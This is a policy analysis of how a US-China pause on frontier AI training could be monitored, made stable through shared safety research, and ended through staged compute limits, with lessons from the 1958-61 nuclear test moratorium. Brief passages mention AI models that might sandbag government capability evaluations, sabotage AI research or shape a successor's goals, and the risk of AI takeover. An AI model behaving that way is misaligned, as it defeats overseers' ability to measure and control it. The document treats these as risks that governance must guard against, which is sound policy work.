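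A freeze would also protect less if construction became faster. Epoch AI notes that robots and AI-designed projects could shorten the times in its table, though it considers this very speculative. In Plan A's version of the 2030s, robots build factories and data centres in large numbers. A country with enough robots might recover from a ten-year freeze in months, even if it had obeyed every rule about chips. Negotiators who relied on construction times would need to measure how quickly each side could build, and to extend the freeze to industrial robots if construction became too fast.

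## Can shared safety research weaken the incentive to sprint?

Caps on chips and limits on construction reduce how fast a country could sprint. Shared safety research works on the motive instead.

Writers use "shared safety research" for arrangements that require very different things of governments. Under matched effort, two countries each do an agreed amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. If they also publish the results, each can use what the other learns. If they open their training methods to each other, outsiders can see how every new model is made and object to it. Each further disclosure also gives more help to a rival that later decides to sprint.

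### Matched effort in Gan's model

Gan models a term that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. In the baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full-speed rate, so its models are more dangerous than the leader's at the same capability. Over a 36-month pause, the term lowers the simulated chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of 32 percent before rounding. The cut is 22 percent for a 12-month pause and 39 percent for a 24-month one.

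Gan then applies the 32 percent cut to the monitoring game, in which a mutual pause had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The payoffs from racing and from a successful breakout stay the same.

| | Baseline | With matched safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both pause | 10% | 6.8% |
| Payoff from a mutual pause | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Most that either side will pay for (findings per month) | 0.056 | 0.059 |
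| Shortest workable response window (months) | 6.89 | 5.44 |
| Last month at which both sides would comply | 18.9 | 25.5 |

When governments gain more from a pause, they are less tempted to cheat, so inspectors can deter cheating with less monitoring. Governments will also do more to keep the agreement. These effects shorten the response window that cooperation needs, and the follower's catch-up time does not fall to 5.44 months until month 25.5.

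Safety research does not change the catch-up time, because it has no effect on capability growth in the model. A leader would have less time to answer a breakout in month 25 than in month 18. By the same formulas, a breakout would succeed 73 percent of the time under the least monitoring that deters cheating, up from 68 percent. Matched research therefore makes a calculating rival less likely to cheat, but leaves the other side more exposed to a rival that cheats anyway.

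The extra six and a half months depend on a step that Gan offers only as an illustration. The simulation cut the risk by a third, but the risk started at 2.3 percent, so it fell by 0.7 percentage points. Taking 0.7 points off the game's 10 percent would extend the agreement by only about a month and a half.

The shared-research term matters more if AI develops slowly. With a 36-month takeoff, a compliant 36-month pause still leaves a 10.3 percent chance of catastrophe, of which 8.9 points come from the follower's less careful programme. Matched research lowers the total to 1.5 percent and moves the last workable date from month 19.1 to month 31.7, when the game stops applying. The term's value depends largely on how unsafe the follower would otherwise be.

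Verification would add to the cost. Gan finds that the gain disappears if monitoring becomes 27 percent more expensive, but inspectors already checking the pause might cover the safety programme for a smaller increase.

### Safety knowledge that a cheater keeps

In Gan's game, a follower that breaks out loses the benefit of matched research because it returns to its own weaker programme. But a real country that breaks out in month 20 keeps 20 months of findings. Those findings make its sprint less likely to end in disaster, which is good for everyone if the pause fails but also makes breaking the pause more attractive.

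If the 32 percent cut applied to every outcome in the game, including a breakout and a race, the payoff would rise from 1.0 to about 1.4 for a race and from 3.2 to 3.5 for a breakout. The payoff for a mutual pause would stay at 2.6. Each country would then gain 1.2 from cooperating instead of 1.5. The shortest workable window would be 12.6 months, longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so the two governments could not reach an agreement.

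This is an extreme case. Early in a pause neither side would have learned much, and a country in a hurry might not use what it knew. But the case does suggest which research would help make a pause more stable. Months of testing before each new model, or a safer design that needs ten times the compute, reduce risk mainly for developers who can go slowly. A technique that anyone could add to a model in an afternoon would make the world safer, but it would not make the pause more stable.

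Publishing results strengthens both effects, because a country that sprints still has its rival's findings. Publication is most valuable if cooperation fails, and Gan's simulations give some idea of how much protection it would offer then. In one set, the leader pauses alone for a year while the follower races, and each country's AI stays dangerous until it reaches the final milestone. The chance of catastrophe is 94 percent. It falls to 62 percent if the follower's own safety research proceeds at the leader's normal rate, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

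### A floor for published safety research

The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring each frontier company to use a minimum share of its compute for published safety research or donate that compute to outside nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise to perhaps 25 percent, alongside a separate minimum for serving customers. The group thinks an international version of this domestic rule would look broadly similar.

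The group requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable, and the company knows far more than an inspector about why it ran an experiment. Under a publication rule, auditors mainly have to check that the work has been published. A company could still spend the compute on capability research, but it would pay for all of it and its competitors would get the results for free.

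Requiring companies to publish everything could make the research less useful. Companies would not run safety experiments on their production code if they had to release it, so they might study models that differ from the ones they sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish results and most code, but exempt code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability advances became public.

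Starting at 5 percent would do little harm even if the rule failed and companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until they produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor. As an alternative, the group suggests keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much each company's models would gain from it.

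Even honest safety research improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for published safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. On that assumption, a company that did this safety work and was allowed to use 5 percent for capability research would progress as though it were using 10 percent.

The spillover matters more in a full pause, where nobody may do capability research directly. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed spends half its compute on capabilities, and a tenth as much compute gives about a third of the pace. A 5 percent spillover would therefore allow progress at roughly a third of full speed. Actual progress would be slower because a paused developer could not do the large training runs that turn findings into better models. The findings would accumulate until the pause ended.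 Both sides could read them, so neither would gain a lead, but both could sprint faster. The group accepts that a safety minimum would complicate a pause for this reason, but still considers it desirable.

Safety learning also grows more slowly than the compute devoted to it. Under Gan's assumptions, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. Even so, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 57 percent if the leader took that compute from customers and kept racing at full speed.

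A floor also sets the quantity of research but not its quality. A company gains little from excellent safety work that its competitors can use for free, so it could fill its quota with cheap experiments that nobody needs. A government that expected to read its rival's results could do the same. One of Plan A's co-authors suggests large public subsidies for alignment research, or temporary patents on safety techniques. A patent holder could deploy more capable models for a while, which would encourage good work but also bring back some of the competition that the pause had stopped.

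### Opening the training methods

Plan A goes much further, with what it calls total research transparency. Companies would make almost all their code, algorithms and experiments public as the work happened. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. To stop anyone from copying the weights, the plan would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out. Anyone could buy time on the same machines and run experiments on unfinished models.

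The blog Planned Obsolescence explains why outsiders want this. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. When METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, it had to justify each question in advance. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small team could discuss them. If the methods were open, scientists could notice problems they had not thought to ask about.

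Openness would also weaken the commercial motive to race, because competitors could immediately copy a faster but riskier algorithm. A country that sprinted after years of total transparency would have few secret methods, so the outcome would depend more on chips.

Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that sharing research would cause companies to lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. Chinese laboratories would openly receive many of the American innovations that they now get through distillation. METR is working on a more limited system built on outside auditors. Anthropic's essay about AI leadership in 2028 argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in compute, though the company has a commercial interest in that advantage.

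In Gan's terms, openness would speed up diffusion. If the follower copied at twice the baseline rate, the simple catch-up formula gives about 8.2 months instead of 12 at the start of a pause. Around month 19, the loss would be about a month and a half, roughly as much as matched safety research takes off the window that cooperation needs. If a government agreed to both terms, their effects might cancel out.

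The same Plan A co-author estimates how much capability progress would reach covert projects under three levels of openness. The most open is total transparency. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure site and release redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the strictest level, they also stay inside but release almost nothing except finished models.

| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information available to the outside world |
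|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project could obtain the compute half only by stealing the finished weights. Under total transparency, the total is half of 67 percent (algorithms and data) plus half of 10 percent (compute), or about 38 percent.

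Every figure in the table is a judgement, because nobody has run a regime like these. Plan A calls its leak rates very rough and says its team lacks security expertise. The totals also depend on how much progress comes from compute. Plan A's governments would try to make compute the main source of improvement, and if it supplied three quarters, total transparency would leak about 24 percent.

Plan A favors the most open regime because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which designs to ban, and under algorithmic security outsiders could not check those decisions. A negotiator worried mainly about a breakout might reasonably choose filtered transparency, which gives up more than half of the useful information but reduces the leak by about a third.

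### What countries and companies have shared so far

Scientists from both countries have agreed on what to study. Singapore held an international meeting on AI safety research in April 2025 and another in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results of the second meeting. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The urgent topics include safety tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies use to oversee other AI.

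A companion report describes current practice in managing AI agents (systems that act on their own), using information from leading developers. Its principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The contributors took part as individuals, so their consensus does not commit their employers or governments to any amount of research.

Casper and colleagues argue that safety research often serves rivals' mutual interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. That exception covers much of the relevant research, because companies build many safety techniques into the training methods they most want to protect. The consensus also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In Gan's model, by contrast, new safety knowledge lowers risk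 automatically, so it probably overstates what research alone would achieve.

Companies have found even limited exchanges difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are American, and anyone could already use the models.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have so far produced little that researchers could use. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular exchanges (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The meeting brought a promise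 of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Exchanging test methods would be a small step towards publishing results. Matching each other's research effort would require much more, because each government would have to know what safety research its own companies do before it could prove anything to the other. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the planned channel for reporting AI incidents, Lee and Hedlin argue that neither country's companies supply even the information that the channel would need. No US federal law specifically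 requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broader powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body dedicated to AI safety.

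## How could training be resumed in stages?

Even if safety research went well, governments would still have to agree on how much training to allow and when. To raise a compute limit in stages, they would have to decide what triggers each increase, what the limit covers, how fast it rises and how to settle disagreements.

### What could trigger a step

A limit on training could rise on a calendar date, when AI systems pass an agreed test, or when a joint body decides that conditions are right. Finke grades conditions like these on how accurately they reflect whether developing AI has become safer, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have precedent. He gives accuracy the most weight because he assumes that governments willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

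| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Governments have set up a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

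If each stage began on a set date, its timing would not depend on how safe AI had become. Tying each stage to progress on safety would link it most closely to how safe AI is, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Finke sketches several tests without recommending any, and he thinks none would be enough alone.

One test would be to pay people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In research that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on who attacked it and for how long, so a treaty would have to specify both. A stricter test would require a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, but many developers consider such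 a proof out of reach.

Governments could also count harmful incidents involving models already in use. A good record would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. Companies, by contrast, would profit from passing safety tests whether or not their systems were safe.

All of these tests apply to models that already exist, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A good result at one limit is therefore useful evidence about the next only if the step between them is small. Scher and colleagues' draft would already let its technical body evaluate any model trained within the limits, and the body would use the results to decide whether the limits needed changing.

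A joint body could judge the evidence as a whole. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the answer, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. He suggests the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians do with the Millennium Prize Problems.

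Finke's own recommendation combines a five-year term with a joint body that governments would create at the start. This body would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and governments would have to approve them. If governments could not agree in time, they could use the two-year extension or end the agreement.

Finke bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they had agreed on measures to prevent it. AI develops too fast for governments to delay limits in this way, so he would apply them from the first day and leave only the exit conditions for later. Governments could then see how the limits affected safety research before writing those conditions.

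Finke would let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances only while a country outside the agreement might catch up. He would require four months' notice, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has no end date, requires 12. A country that left under the draft would also have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it complied, its withdrawal would not free a stockpile of chips for training. However, a country that left to race would have little reason to comply, and the others might have to enforce the rule with sanctions or force.

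### Limiting the largest run or all research

The draft starts by limiting the largest training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Other proposals start much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would ban runs above 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit. Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ takes about ten doublings, or two and a half years if it doubles every three months. An agreement on how fast the limit rises would therefore leave much unsettled unless it also set the starting limit.

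A ramp could raise the limit and keep the draft's procedure for approving runs. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it would use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

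The two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would also restrict processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations a second (roughly 10,000 H100s) and the other to 10²⁰ (roughly 100,000). At the higher speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 116 days, and one ten times as large would take more than three years. Without a speed limit, a developer with a large cluster could exceed its allowance in days. Inspectors could check the speed before training began by counting the chips a developer had connected.

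None of these rules would stop a company from running thousands of smaller experiments, which would produce most of its algorithmic progress. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would therefore limit all the compute that a company uses for research and development. According to one estimate, final training runs used only about a tenth of one laboratory's research and development compute in one year.

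Each company would face a hard annual cap, with a tax that rose as its use approached the cap. A separate cap on single runs would keep the company from using its whole allowance on one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by presenting an approved safety case, a documented argument that it could manage the risks of faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to do safety work.

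A cap suits a danger that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, such as a loss of control, while a tax suits harms that grow gradually. The tax would also automatically restrain companies less as research became more profitable, because they would be willing to pay more. felipecalerof sees this partly as a benefit, since it would release some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed limit. But a tax could be a serious weakness in an agreement between rival governments, because either could quietly refund it to its own companies.

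Research compute is also harder to monitor than a single large run, because companies spread it across many experiments. A company could report research as customer use or divide itself into several firms, each with its own cap. Inspectors could roughly estimate research compute by subtracting customer use from the company's total, but this would not expose a company that lied about which work was for customers. Caps on each company would also restrain the leaders most and let followers catch up. In an agreement between two countries, the one with more companies would get a larger allowance unless negotiators capped the national total.

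### The AI Futures Project's sequence

The AI Futures Project would mainly limit how companies divide their compute and how they use AI in their own research. Its proposed stages for American companies begin with a complete halt, which needs the least preparation. The same stages could be a way out of an international pause, since each later stage allows more development under closer supervision.

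In the first stage, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop frontier training. They could still prepare by generating training data, and their engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. To limit how much data companies stockpile, the group would have them agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. These rules would matter more in a long pause.

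The next stage could combine the 25 percent floor for published safety research with a 70 percent minimum for customers, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. The government would also measure how capable the companies' internal models are and change the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on these measurements, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

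A cap on the share of compute a company may spend on capabilities works less well after a pause than before one, because the compute it allows grows with the company's stock of chips. If a company's hardware had grown sixteenfold, 5 percent of it would equal 80 percent of the compute the company owned when the pause began. A company that had spent half its compute on capabilities before the pause, as Gan's model assumes, could then spend 1.6 times as much on them. To hold it at the old level, regulators would have to set the share at about 3 percent and keep lowering it as the company bought more chips.

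The group also describes an alternative to the shares, and recommends choosing one or the other. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would also usually get each model before the company could use it for research. The group's modelling suggests this rule would allow faster progress than the shares while AI was weaker, and slower progress once it became more capable. The group prefers that pattern because time is most valuable late in the process.

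After a two-year pause, however, every existing model would already be more than nine months old, so the rule would not slow the first new training runs. It would begin to matter once a new model appeared, because that model could not help build the next one for nine months. The rule would therefore suit the later part of a ramp, while a limit on the size of runs would control the beginning. Auditors would still have to decide what counted as AI research, which is harder than measuring compute.

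The last stage would replace these measures with a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company would cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would combine their estimates and might require each company to keep its risk below about 1 percent a month. A company could move quickly if it could make a good case that doing so was safe, or use a less efficient but safer method to lower its risk.

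The 1 percent figure comes from the group's illustrative guess that regulation could reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies that each carried a 1 percent monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. An international ramp might last much longer, and even a single project at 1 percent a month would accumulate a 70 percent risk over ten years. Negotiators would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate.

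A risk limit would also be the easiest stage for a government to abuse. An assessor who favoured one company could hide the bias in a judgement about probabilities, whereas false compute figures are easier to expose. The group thinks the United States and China would find it harder to agree on assessors than a single government would find it to choose them, and that an international version would need more transparency at every stage. Without preparation, even the opening halt might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could quickly confirm that the other was using its chips only to serve customers.

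### How fast the limit would have to rise

In the earlier example of a two-year pause, hardware doubles every six months. If developers started with just enough hardware for the largest permitted run, they finish the pause with 16 times the compute the limit allows for a single run.

Let g be the number of times hardware doubles each year, r the number of times the limit doubles each year during the ramp, and T the length of the pause in years. The pause leaves a gap of gT doublings. During the ramp, the limit gains r − g doublings on the hardware each year, so the gap closes after

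gT / (r − g) years.

In the example, g is 2 and T is 2, so the gap is four doublings. If the limit doubles every three months, r is 4 and the gap closes in two years.

| Months since the ramp began | Hardware | Limit on a single run | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16-fold |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 8-fold |
| 12 | 64 | 16 | 4-fold |
| 18 | 128 | 64 | 2-fold |
| 24 | 256 | 256 | None |

Here the hardware and the limit both start at 1 when the pause begins. If the limit doubled every two months instead, it would catch up with the hardware in one year. If it doubled every six months, it would rise only as fast as the hardware and never catch up.

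The result depends heavily on how fast hardware grows. The next table adds two cases. In one, hardware doubles every nine months, close to the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. In the other, it doubles every six months during the pause, and both sides then cap their stocks.

| The limit doubles every | Hardware doubles every 6 months | Hardware doubles every 9 months | Both sides cap chips when the pause ends |
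|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 year | 7 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 months | Never | 4 years | 2 years |
| 12 months | Never | Never | 4 years |

If hardware keeps doubling every six months, legal training runs have to grow very quickly to close the gap. A limit that doubles every three months rises sixteenfold a year, compared with about fourfold a year for the largest training runs before any pause. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the effective compute in the largest run would rise 48-fold a year, compared with 12-fold before the pause.

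Regulators could raise the limit more slowly, but then the gap would grow. Suppose they wanted effective compute to rise only fourfold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, they could raise the limit by only a third each year. Hardware would quadruple, so the gap would triple every year. A slow ramp can close the gap only if hardware grows more slowly than the limit, as it would under a cap.

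A wide gap causes problems even if nobody cheats at first. felipecalerof argues that as chips and algorithms improve, reaching the limit gets cheaper, more countries and companies can exceed it, and the possible gain from doing so increases. He recommends that a slowdown last through the period when preparation is most useful, which he expects to come shortly before AI reaches dangerous capabilities. If the limit rose quickly to use up the accumulated hardware, developers could instead speed through that period.

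Closing the gap would remove the danger of a sudden jump in the size of the largest run when the agreement ends, but the hardware would remain. At the start of the ramp, a party that ignored the limit could do a run 16 times as large as the rules allowed in the time the permitted run took with the original stock of chips. If that was 90 days and inspectors discovered the violation after 30, the run would already be more than five times the limit. With the original stock, it would have reached only a third of the limit.

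A party that waited until later in the ramp to break out would have other advantages. It would have learned from the larger runs the rules allowed, and its laboratories would already be staffed for frontier training. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a lawful run from one about to exceed its limit. A ramp therefore slows lawful training but leaves breakout capacity in place, and others have less and less time to respond unless the parties also cap chips.

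### Who decides, and who gains from a deadlock

Plan A details how governments would monitor and destroy compute, but not how they would settle disputes over what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, calls this a serious gap. In Plan A's scenario, the dispute over AI that learns on the job ends only when the two presidents reach a settlement through bargaining and threats. The critic argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of bargaining. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, accepted a procedure for resolving trade disputes. The critic also doubts that the omission is accidental, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

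One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author argued that research transparency and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answered that governments might refuse to sign without more structure, because they would be accepting a definite danger, a rival able to wreck their economy, in return for protection against an uncertain one. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that can detect a launch, whereas with AI the warning might come from a panel of experts who often disagreed.

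The author's reply is reasonable if serious disputes are rare, but raising the limit in stages would make them regular. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP by doubling the limit each time would require about ten decisions, and each would help one side more than the other. The lack of a procedure is therefore a bigger problem for resuming training than for pausing it.

Some supporters of Plan A similarly complain that the draft by Scher and colleagues has no real plan for ending the halt. The draft lists conditions that governments might consider, and an appendix describes how they could build up to the full agreement in stages. The final stage, in which the world safely creates superintelligence, takes up one sentence. Defenders reply that the draft creates a body with the power to change the limits, and that its members will know far more about safety than anyone writing today.

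This reply explains who would decide, but not what would happen if they disagreed. Critics also worry that banning much AI research would slow the safety work needed to end the pause. The draft lets the technical body approve exceptions, including safety evaluations that need runs above the limit, but either the United States or China could veto them. Finke's plan would leave time to write the missing conditions, but the agreement could expire if governments rejected them.

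The default outcome when governments disagree could matter more than the conditions for resuming training, because a government that prefers the default could get it by refusing to agree.

| Rule | What happens in a deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each increase needs both governments' consent | The limit stays the same | The side that is catching up |
| The limit rises on schedule unless both governments stop it | The limit keeps rising | The side with more chips and finished data centres |
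| An emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it | The higher limit returns | The side whose training caused the alarm |
| The agreement ends unless both governments renew it | All limits end at once | The side better prepared to sprint |

The United States currently has more compute and better models, so it would usually gain if the limit rose automatically. China would usually gain if the limit stayed the same, because American companies could not use their extra chips for larger runs while Chinese companies caught up in algorithms and hardware. China's advantage would be only partial, since the United States could still run more AI systems below the limit. The critic of Plan A points out that China already leads in producing electricity and power plants, and if it had more data centres, it might become the side that wanted automatic increases.

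Under the draft, either country could veto a higher limit in the Executive Council, and either country's inspectors could block an individual run above 10²² FLOP. Blocking individual runs could be more disruptive. If China rejected American runs, the United States could reject Chinese ones in return, and the two countries might end up with an effective limit of 10²² FLOP that neither had negotiated. Requiring inspectors to give technical reasons for a refusal, and allowing appeals, would make this less likely.

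Even if resumption depended on tests, someone would have to certify the results, and a government that expected to lose from the next step could still dispute the method or call for more testing. Finke suggests governments could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough. That might stop a minor party from blocking everyone else, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to the group.

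felipecalerof offers two ways to reduce the number of decisions. Governments could agree on automatic circuit-breakers that would tighten the limits when a measurement crossed a set level. They could also adopt a schedule in advance that would apply unless they overrode it. Both would shift the argument to the beginning, when neither side yet knew exactly which rule would favour it.

Negotiators could combine a schedule of small increases with a limited right of delay. Suppose a limit was due to double every three months, and each of two governments could postpone each increase once, for three months. A government with real concerns would have time to investigate, but neither could block the increases permanently. If both used every delay, the limit would double every nine months, and ten doublings would take seven and a half years instead of two and a half. Hardware grows faster than that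 in the example, so the gap between the limit and the hardware would widen throughout. Governments could safely allow each other this much delay only if they had also capped chip stockpiles.

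## What happened when earlier arms limits ended?

Governments have never had to end an AI pause, but they have seen arms limits expire or collapse. The four cases closest to the terms proposed for AI are the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, and New START, the US-Russian nuclear warhead treaty that expired in February 2026.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

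The moratorium stopped only nuclear test explosions. Governments could keep designing and building weapons, just as AI companies could keep buying chips during a pause that stops only training.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests began without a treaty. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, while the three negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by William Ogle, a Los Alamos scientist who helped run the American tests.

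Both countries rushed to test before the halt. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, counts 77 American nuclear tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, and 34 Soviet tests, up from 16. The Soviet Union had not finished when the Americans stopped, and it tested twice more in November.

No rule in the nuclear test moratorium limited preparation for further tests. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history of the Nevada test site, describes a goal of being able to resume full-scale tests within 90 days. Workers dug new tunnels and shafts. Eisenhower decided that experiments with very little nuclear material were not weapon tests, and Los Alamos then ran 35 of them. Most released less energy than a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. The government suspended plans for peaceful nuclear explosions, including one to dig a harbour in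 Alaska, because nobody could easily tell them from weapon tests. Inspectors of an AI pause would have a similar problem telling inference from training.

The two sides also had not agreed on how the moratorium would end. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that it would expire at the end of the month, and that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. For the next 20 months each side refrained from testing only by choice. The talks stalled over inspections, which the United States wanted and the Soviet Union saw as espionage.

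On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb of about 150 kilotons. According to the official history, it carried out 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, with a combined yield greater than that of all earlier test series by all countries. The largest bomb yielded 50 megatons. Ogle's book instead gives 45 tests in 65 days and 63 megatons for the largest. According to a tally published by the Federation of American Scientists, 220 of the 285 megatons the Soviet Union ever released in tests came in 1961 and 1962.

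A programme of that size takes more than two days to prepare. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which summarises a US intelligence estimate written that week, judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, after contingency work at the test sites had gone on "for many months". It also judged that missile defence was the strongest technical motive and that the Berlin crisis determined the timing. The fuller text, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), raises the possibility that the Soviet Union had stockpiled weapons without testing them and now wanted to check that they worked.

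The United States resumed underground testing much sooner than atmospheric testing. President Kennedy had allowed preliminary planning in June. He announced a return to underground testing on 5 September, and the first American test followed ten days later, with a yield of 2.6 kilotons. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had asked what could be done within two, four and six weeks. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against the quickest options, partly because an almost immediate explosion would support Soviet claims that the United States had been preparing all along. Kennedy did not approve an atmospheric series in the Pacific until March 1962, and it began that spring, more than half a year after the first Soviet test.

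Accounts of American readiness to resume testing differ. The official history credits the work in Nevada with keeping the site able to resume, while the foreword to Ogle's book says the country had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure and found the return "technically agonizing". Ogle's colleagues offer an explanation consistent with both accounts, which is that programmes for nuclear rockets, peaceful explosions and the detection of foreign tests had kept the key scientists together, but the construction crews and equipment had largely dispersed. Ogle's colleagues attribute the scientists' availability to luck, because nobody had planned it as a precaution.

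Whether the two countries made up for the tests they missed during the halt depends on the baseline. They carried out 244 tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with the 192 they would have carried out from 1959 to 1962 at the 1957 rate, or 444 at the 1958 rate. The rush before the halt inflated the 1958 figure. The Soviet lead was brief, as the United States carried out 96 tests in 1962 and the Soviet Union 79.

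The number of tests is a poor guide to how far weapons advanced. During the moratorium, American laboratories certified several untested designs based on theory and computer models. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that when tests resumed, some of these weapons worked and others did not. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, and his laboratory depended on testing. Still, algorithms left untested during an AI pause could bring developers similar surprises afterward.

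The American military concluded that it should never again be caught unprepared. When the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on several safeguards, one of which, Safeguard C, committed the country to staying ready to resume testing promptly in those environments. The Air Force kept special aircraft and crews and rehearsed with them. As a return to atmospheric testing came to seem less likely, money and attention went elsewhere. By 1975 the programme had in effect ended, and President Ford had deleted "promptly" from the commitment. Underground tests, which the treaty permitted, continued until 1992, with 713 at the Nevada site alone.

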